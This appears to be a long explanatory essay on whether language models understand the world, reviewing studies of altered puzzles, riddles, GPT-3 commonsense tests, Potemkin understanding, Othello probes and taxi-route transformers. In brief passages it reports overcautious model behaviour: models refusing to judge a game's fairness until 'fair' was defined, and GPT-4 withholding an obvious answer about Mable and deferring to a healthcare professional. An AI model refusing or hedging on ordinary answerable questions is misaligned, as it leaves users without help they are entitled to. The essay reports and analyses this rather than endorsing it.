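All nine models did better after the rewording, so resemblance to the famous puzzle must have caused some of the errors. On the full set of 97 easy versions, o1 gave a wrong answer close to the original puzzle's solution 22 times.

But the models still failed more than a third of the reworded questions, which were supposed to be obvious, so the familiar wording accounts for only part of the problem. Rewording may also help less than it seems to. According to an appendix to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, the researchers had models write the new versions and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

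OpenAI's o1 scores much lower on questions that have been slightly changed, and mistaking the changes for typing errors can't explain most of the drop. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 158 questions in Chinese, each with a small change that altered the answer. One asked when two cars 300 kilometres apart will meet if they're driving in opposite directions, which a friendly reader might take to mean towards each other. o1 scored 86 per cent on the originals and 30 per cent on the altered versions. When told that the questions contained no mistakes and asked to read them literally, it still scored only 41 per cent on the altered versions.

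The promise also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original questions from 82 to 44 per cent. Yan and colleagues noticed that models often became too fussy about wording, for instance refusing to say whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair". SaliTrap contains no ordinary requests, so it could not have detected this side effect.

General instructions help less with altered puzzles than in SaliTrap. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models on 149 altered versions of classic puzzles. The models reasoned step by step and got between 22 and 50 per cent right. Telling them not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions added only 5 to 10 points. These models may be too weak to solve some of the puzzles in any wording, so some of the remaining errors could reflect a real lack of ability.

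### Noticing a change and using it

Yan and colleagues found that reasoning models did not do much better on altered questions, which suggests that haste is not the main problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27 per cent on the altered versions without extended thinking and 25 per cent with it.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how the reasoning goes wrong. One of its puzzles adapts the problem of counting rabbits that breed every month, but makes the first pair permanently infertile. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growing population. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which involves moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo.

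To separate detecting a changed condition from using it, the researchers had another model judge from the early reasoning whether the condition had been detected. On altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected it 82 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a related model without reasoning training. But when they had detected it, QwQ-32B answered correctly 49 per cent of the time and the other model 59 per cent. The margins of error are wide, but a second set of problems gave a similar result. Neither model reliably used the condition even after detecting it.

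### People make the opposite mistake

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which counting the days is enough to explain.

| Who answered | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
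|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from inventing a clever explanation where a plain one was enough. To test whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers showed the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

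People may have done better on the altered riddles partly because they didn't know the originals. Someone who had heard the one about the horse many times might blurt out the old answer too. The experiment also can't separate unused knowledge from haste. No model used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for an answer with only a one-sentence explanation, while people had no time limit. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent right overall, so the mistake isn't inevitable for a model that answers quickly.

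### Does knowledge count if someone has to ask for it?

Even if better tests showed that models have nearly all the facts they fail to use, people would still disagree about whether the models understand cars and funnels.

The argument against them is that understanding includes knowing when a fact matters. A driver who can explain red lights in a classroom but drives through them whenever the radio is on shouldn't have a licence. Fascendini and colleagues argue that solving problems takes knowing when to use a strategy as well as how, and cite research in which young children gradually learned to tell trick questions from straightforward ones. In common-sense problems, knowing when a fact matters is most of the task. Anyone who thinks to ask the model "Does the car have to be there?" has already solved the car-wash problem, and a user who needs the advice won't think to ask.

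The argument that models do understand starts from the fact that people also need prompting. Another riddle in the same experiment describes a boat full of people without a single person on board. The answer is that they are all married. People who miss it know that "single" can mean unmarried, and would say so if asked, so we still think they understand the word. If failing to think of something at the right moment showed a lack of understanding, we would have to say that people don't understand many things they can easily explain.

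A critic can reply that riddles are meant to trick people, whereas far fewer people than models get the car-wash question wrong. That is fair, but the dispute is then about how often a model fails to use a fact and how easily it is distracted from it. The driver in the example understands red lights but can't reliably act on that understanding, and the unreliability may matter more to other people on the road than the understanding does.

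It might also be reasonable for a model to rely on a question's resemblance to familiar ones. Questions that look like riddles nearly always have a trick, and walking is good advice for most short trips. Fascendini and colleagues consider this defence and answer that the models still fail to check whether the usual assumption holds in the case at hand. Newman says that his own thinking relies on learned patterns too, but he was struck that GPT-4 never seemed to notice it was confused.

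The more a prompt gives away, the less the answer shows about what the model already knew. If the model only agrees that sand runs out of a funnel, that shows very little. Finding the problem after a general reminder to check the tools is much stronger evidence, because the model has to work out which fact matters. GLM-5.1 often found the problem without any reminder.

The missing experiment would give models the same reminder before possible and impossible versions of each request, including the ones they failed outright. If a model objected to the funnel but accepted a bucket, it would be hard to argue that it didn't understand what a funnel does, though it would still be a poor adviser if it needed the reminder every time.

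## The case that an understanding of the world is missing

People who think that language models lack understanding argue that a system trained on text learns which words go together, so it has nothing to reason from where people leave the obvious unsaid. Models can predict that sand will run out of a funnel because people have written a good deal about funnels, but hardly anyone writes that a car stays in the driveway when its owner walks away.

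### What text leaves out

The computer scientist Yejin Choi argues in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?* that chatbots have missed some everyday facts because people find those facts too trivial to state online.

Choi's best-known example is the question of how long 30 items of clothing take to dry in the sun if five items took five hours. They all dry at once, so the answer is still five hours, but ChatGPT said 30. After the question became popular, ChatGPT began to get it right. Choi then reordered the sentence, and GPT-4 got it wrong for a month or two. Once it got that version right too, Choi asked about a shirt that dries in three hours and a pair of trousers that takes five, and ChatGPT went back to multiplying.

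Someone who knows how washing dries doesn't have to learn each version separately. Choi doesn't report how often each version failed, and the trap resembles the widget puzzle, where GPT-3 learned the trick from two examples. But you would expect a system that had learned only a pattern of words, not how washing dries, to lose the trick as soon as the wording changed.

In Choi's view, GPT-4 had acquired more common sense than any earlier system, but that common sense was "strikingly brittle". Choi's laboratory also wrote down a large number of everyday rules, trained a network on them, and found that the network generalised quickly. If that is right, the gap is in the training data, and developers could fill much of it.

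In 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis concluded that GPT-3 had only "a tunnel-vision understanding of how words relate to one another", and they repeat that verdict in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (2025). They don't expect common sense to emerge from more data. Mind Matters' *Common sense is still out of reach for chatbots* reprints passages in which they call for research on how to reason directly about things that take up space and persist over time, such as a car in a driveway.

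Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models learn to predict the wrong thing. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes his prediction: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His alternative, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. Ideally, a system watching a car pull out would predict an empty driveway and ignore the moving leaves. A second system would act and learn from the consequences. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had never seen before on command. That is a success for LeCun's approach, but it doesn't rule out learning the same things from text.

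The xcorr blog post *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) tests the related idea that words need grounding in experience of the world. It uses 1,000 sets of three everyday objects from which many people had already picked the odd one out. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and a perfect predictor of the majority would score about 92 per cent. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, GPT-4 chose the anchor because it is heavy, while most people chose the banana peel, presumably because the other two are man-made.

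However, GPT-4's answer had just stated that banana peels are organic, so the model didn't lack that fact. The people also saw pictures, while GPT-4 was given only words, and such a question has no objectively right answer. The test shows that GPT-4 and people treat different properties as important. That could come from a lack of experience, but it also fits the view that GPT-4 has the knowledge and doesn't use it.

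### Grape juice, frogs and a dead cow

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis wrote roughly 80 short prompts describing everyday situations for GPT-3 to continue. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. He ran nearly every prompt twice, once at a setting where GPT-3 always gave its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs.

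Some of the failures resemble the later car-wash mistake. In one prompt, someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 had the person drink it and then wrote, "You are now dead." Sniffing a suspicious drink is a typical detail in stories about poison, and this cue evidently outweighed the fact that grape juice is harmless.

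In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. These are the results from *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Situation | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer GPT-3 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Right |
| A table is wider than the doorway | Cut the door in half with a table saw | Take the legs off the table | Right |
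| A lawyer's only clean outfit is a bathing suit | The lawyer wears it to court | It isn't normally appropriate, but the lawyer could make excuses | Half right |
| Jack already has a top, so what should his friends buy? | He will get a top | He will like a bottom | Wrong |
| Where are the clothes left at the dry cleaner's? | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The story drifts to a cremation association | The ash makes the lemonade more bitter | Right |

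Neither version reasoned before it continued the prompt. If the lack of reasoning had caused the errors, they should have remained until the model was allowed to reason first. But OpenAI trained a better model, and its immediate answers improved. The result also weakens the argument that the errors prove text can't teach a model about the world, because the newer GPT-3 had learned from text too.

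Alexander sees a pattern in this. Critics find trivial tasks that a model fails and say these tasks require real intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find others. But Alexander doesn't claim this refutes Marcus. Programmers could fix any particular blunder made by ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, and ELIZA would still have no real intelligence.

Davis and Marcus (2022) responded by running the whole set again. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* reports 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers in 80 runs. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The errors had disappeared from a few prompts, but they were still common across the whole set.

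They also objected to Alexander's method, because a test that uses only earlier failures can reveal improvement but not decline. As an example of decline, the older model correctly worked out that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven, while the newer one said five. Randomness can also look like improvement. A model that had a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and never improved, would still pass about three of any six prompts it had just failed.

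Their own count has a weakness in the other direction, because they graded strictly. In one reply, the model advised a diner without a soup spoon to ask the waiter for one, or for a fork or straw if there were no spoons, and they marked this as a failure because of the fork. They acknowledge that the newer model's mistakes were subtler and that it was much less likely to say something bizarre, but a count of successes doesn't show most of that improvement.

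GPT-4 strengthened the case for improvement. In March 2023, the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post: nine that GPT-2 had failed and the six that GPT-3 had failed. The instructions limited each answer to 50 words, so GPT-4 had little room to reason in writing.

Marcus and Davis had already explained why such a result wouldn't impress them. In BLOG@CACM's *How Not to Test GPT-3*, they argue that examples they publish often end up in the training data, so a model that later gets them right may have memorized the answers. They point to the tests psychologists use to check whether a child knows that somebody else can hold a false belief. Models passed the famous versions but made mistakes on new ones. In one, Mark moves the bookmark in a book that Anne is reading. ChatGPT didn't predict that Anne would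 look for the bookmark where she had left it. It also answered that she should start reading from page 60, even though moving the bookmark hadn't changed how much she had read.

Contamination probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's success. One LessWrong reader pointed out that the published posts contained GPT-3's wrong answers but no better ones, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes. Another reader tried rewording a couple of prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. Publishing a mistake also doesn't guarantee that later models will avoid it. In the 2022 set, GPT-3 wrote as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon, which always faces away from the Earth, could see the Earth. Marcus and Davis report in the 2025 essay that a later OpenAI model seemed to make the same mistake.

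Still, if they never count success on a published question but always count failure on a new one, no result could show that a model has common sense. A fairer test would fix the questions in advance, keep them private and give them to people too. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests up to July 2025 but no rerun of the full GPT-3 set, so it isn't clear how today's models would do on it.

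### Would more reasoning have helped GPT-3?

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus blames the errors on "a lack of cognitive models of the world". To check whether reasoning would help, Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 replied that somebody must first bury the cow, which takes a few hours, and that a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months. Its final answer was that the cow would be alive again in nine months.

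This example supports the missing-understanding account better than the grape juice does. GPT-3's reply went through several steps and used a true fact about how long cows are pregnant, but it still accepted that a dead cow could come back to life. The forced-answer account doesn't obviously explain that. But this is one reply from a model that was weak by later standards, and the question was worded as if the cow would live again, which makes the error more likely. As with the question about the Sagrada Família, GPT-3 might have answered correctly if asked directly, but nobody reports asking it whether dead cows come back to life.

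Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that a world model may not be a separate skill that a mind either has or lacks. A five-year-old got 73 per cent of Marcus's questions right, and GPT-3 got 63 per cent. We would still say that the child has a model of the world, just a less developed one than an adult's. Dreaming people also accept absurd events as normal. Alexander suspects that brains predict simple patterns first and build up to deeper ones, and that what we call a world model is the deepest of these. One child is a very small sample, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact score.

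Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. But Marcus saw such failures as signs of a missing foundation, while Alexander saw a gap that was shrinking and might close. Alexander gave a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in this kind of reasoning.

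### Two of Arkoudas's problems

Marcus and Davis mostly gave their models one chance to answer. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Konstantine Arkoudas (2023) let GPT-4 explain itself at length and often told it where it had gone wrong. GPT-4 still failed all 21 problems, most of which Arkoudas had made up to avoid testing its memory.

One problem concerns Mable, whose heart rate was 75 beats per minute at 9 a.m. and whose blood pressure was 120 over 80 at 7 p.m. She died at 11 p.m. Was she alive at noon? Her heart rate and blood pressure show that she was alive at 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. People don't come back to life, so she must have been alive at noon.

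GPT-4's answer correctly stated that both readings showed she was alive when they were taken, but it concluded that nobody could be certain about noon and recommended leaving such questions to a healthcare professional. That recommendation suggests caution as another possible cause of the error. Choi says that after a chatbot's main training, developers coach it to answer carefully, like a lawyer. The medical details may have prompted this caution, much as a short distance prompts advice to walk.

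The other problem is further from everyday life, but it shows the gap between having facts and using them more clearly. Arkoudas described six points, numbered 0 to 5, with 12 lines joining pairs of them. GPT-4 had to colour each point red or green so that no line joined two points of the same colour. This is impossible because points 0, 2 and 4 are all joined to one another, so they need three different colours.

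GPT-4 first described the graph as complete, meaning that a line joins every pair of points, but there is no line between 2 and 3, for example. It then coloured the points red and green in turn, which contradicted its own description, because a complete graph with six points needs six colours. When Arkoudas asked about complete graphs in general, GPT-4 correctly answered that they need as many colours as they have points.

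Arkoudas then allowed a third colour, which makes the problem easy. The only pairs without a line between them are 0 and 5, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3, so each pair can share a colour. GPT-4 got it wrong twice more.

Arkoudas concludes that GPT-4 had memorised facts about graphs without understanding graphs at all. A supporter of the unused-knowledge account could describe the same conversation as a failure to apply knowledge the model had. Arkoudas does not put the model's errors down to carelessness or fatigue, because a person who kept making them under repeated questioning would clearly lack basic concepts.

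This argument is stronger than a list of mistakes in quick answers, since GPT-4 had time, corrections and the relevant facts. But it relies on a comparison with people, and a model can state the theorem about complete graphs without being able to recognise a complete graph, which is rare in people. Arkoudas also reports individual conversations rather than success rates, limits the conclusion to GPT-4, and considers the usual claim that language models lack a model of the world too vague to settle the matter.

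### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models can explain a concept but can't apply it. The paper names this problem after Potemkin villages, fake settlements that supposedly hid the poverty behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

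One argument is that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a haiku and answer a few well-chosen questions about it almost certainly knows what a haiku is. But if a model can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, it could answer the same questions correctly without knowing what a haiku is. High exam scores would therefore be much weaker evidence of understanding in models than in students.

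To test this, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to recognise an example of it, produce one, or edit one as instructed, and called this the potemkin rate. For recognition, they scaled the rate so that 1 means the model did no better than guessing.

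| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Average of seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Given the scaling, the average for recognition means that the models misjudged about 27 of every 100 examples, which is far too many for concepts they could define almost perfectly. R1 did somewhat better than V3 at recognition but worse at editing, so room to think didn't solve the problem.

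Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so the results don't show that this failure is unique to machines. The results also may not extend to everyday facts about cars, which almost nobody defines, because the concepts tested come from textbooks full of definitions. But the results do weaken one argument for the unused-knowledge account, that if a model can state the missing fact on request, it must grasp what the fact implies.

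### A board game inside the network

All these tests judge a model by its answers. Researchers can also look inside a network for a representation of the world, and the clearest success comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which the player then turns over. One move can change many squares, so you have to know what is on the board to know which moves are legal.

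In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, never a board or the rules, yet only 0.01 per cent of its predictions were illegal. In a second test, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, left every game that began with it out of the training data, and tested the network on those games. The error rate was still about 0.02 per cent, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

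They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes of an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they changed its internal record of a disc from one colour to the other. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position could never occur in a legal game.

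This is strong evidence that a system trained to predict sequences can learn more than which items tend to follow which. The network built a model of the board because the model helped it predict moves. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers replaced Texas with California and got Sacramento, is a similar test on a much larger network. But Othello has a few exact rules that every game in the training data followed, while text about everyday life is much less consistent.

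### Good directions from a bad map

A good predictor doesn't always contain a good model of the world. *Transformer* contrasts research on Othello with a later study, published in 2024, in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks learned to give legal turns nearly every time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks had a consistent map. If two routes end at the same junction, the network should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different junctions, the network should be able to tell the junctions apart. Networks trained on the shortest routes often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

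Because of its bad map, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets. A network trained on random journeys through the same city had a much better map and coped better with detours. The study found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games had a coherent model of the board but one trained on tournament games did not.

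A likely explanation is that the shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so the network never has to learn where one leads. Tournament games similarly leave out most bad moves. Ordinary writing may have a similar gap, since people write about driving to the car wash and walking to the shops, but seldom about someone who arrives at a car wash on foot, without a car to wash.

This is some of the best evidence that understanding is missing, because it shows that a system can be nearly perfect in familiar situations and fail in slightly unfamiliar ones. The remedy need not be a new kind of system, since the network trained on random journeys was also a transformer. These networks were small, though, and predicted one turn at a time, with no written reasoning and no other knowledge of cities. A large model might learn a better map, or draw one before answering.

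In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a related test with planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict a planet's path very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation accounts for all such orbits with one formula:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the forces. The researchers gave it that training and then used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions. The formula made no physical sense, and the program found a different one for each sample of solar systems.

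The network could evidently predict orbits without having learned a general law of force. Johannes Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately without such a law, decades before Newton explained them, and few would say that Kepler didn't understand the planets at all. The experiment shows that good predictions don't guarantee an understanding of causes, but it doesn't show that a network needs Newton's law to know where a planet will be. Similarly, a model doesn't need much mechanics to know that a parked car stays where it is.

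### What would count as understanding?

Much of the disagreement comes from three different uses of the word "understanding". Choi and Arkoudas judge understanding largely by whether a system uses what it knows consistently. Researchers can test this by asking unfamiliar questions, changing the wording slightly and comparing the system's answers with people's. Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree. For example, the best models now match people on SimpleBench but often go ahead with the impossible requests in SaliTrap.

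Marcus and LeCun mean something more, an internal model that a system can use to work out what would happen. Researchers can test for such a model too, but only if they can examine the network and know what a correct model would look like. A correct model is easy to describe for a board with 64 squares and much harder for an errand. Researchers also have to decide how accurate the model must be. Most people couldn't draw an exact map of their own town, but they can usually get home when a road is closed. Coping with the closed road seems a better standard than a perfect map, and it is again a matter of consistent use.

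A probe isn't enough to settle the question either, because Vafa and colleagues could read a taxi's current position from their networks about nine times in ten even when the implied map was incoherent. The experiment on altered Othello boards is more convincing because changing the network's internal model changed what the network did.

The third use ties understanding to bodily experience. In one version, common sense comes only from moving through the world and handling things. A model trained only on text would disprove this causal claim if it used common sense as reliably as people do. Choi doubts that a body is necessary, because systems that work only with language can already do so much. In the other version, nothing without experience really understands, however well it answers, so no test of a model's answers could refute it. This version also doesn't explain why a model recommends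 walking to a car wash, because a system without experience could still learn to recommend driving.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, part of his debate with Alexander, Pinker argues that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, while GPT-3 only extended text. The car-wash question fits this complaint, since the user wants a clean car and not just a way to travel 50 metres. But a model that consistently took such goals into account would be hard to tell apart from one that perceived them.

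### Where the holders of this view stand in 2026

Marcus has changed position on part of the question. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's model explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models, and calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" after campaigning for such models for nearly a decade. The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover. The organisation that runs the test reported that Astra outperformed people on 96 per cent of the levels. In one environment, Astra wrote down the current level, the direction of a central hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and what each control did.

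This makes it harder to distinguish the two main explanations. Astra seems to have built its model of the environment partly by writing it down, so its understanding, if that is the right word, depended on having space to reason. The original forced-answer account assumed that the model already had the understanding. Marcus, who used to expect that a big transformer alone would never develop a theory of the world, can now say that the symbols made the difference. Alexander's side can answer that a descendant of GPT-3 learned to use them.

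Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He suspects that Astra will still have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and will do best where a program can check the answer. An errand is a small open-ended task, because nobody states the rules or says there is a puzzle to solve. Davis also gives the newer models credit in some areas. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, he found the reasoning model o1-preview far better than GPT-4 with software tools, and probably comparable on those problems to a strong student of mathematics or physics.

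LeCun has moved further from language models. After leaving Meta, he launched AMI Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars to build world models that predict the effects of actions. The head of Odyssey, another company in the field, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are at an early stage, roughly where language models were with GPT-2. They can also have the same weakness as the taxi networks. World Labs, another developer, warns that a generated city may look perfect from above but turn out to be incoherent when you try to drive through it.
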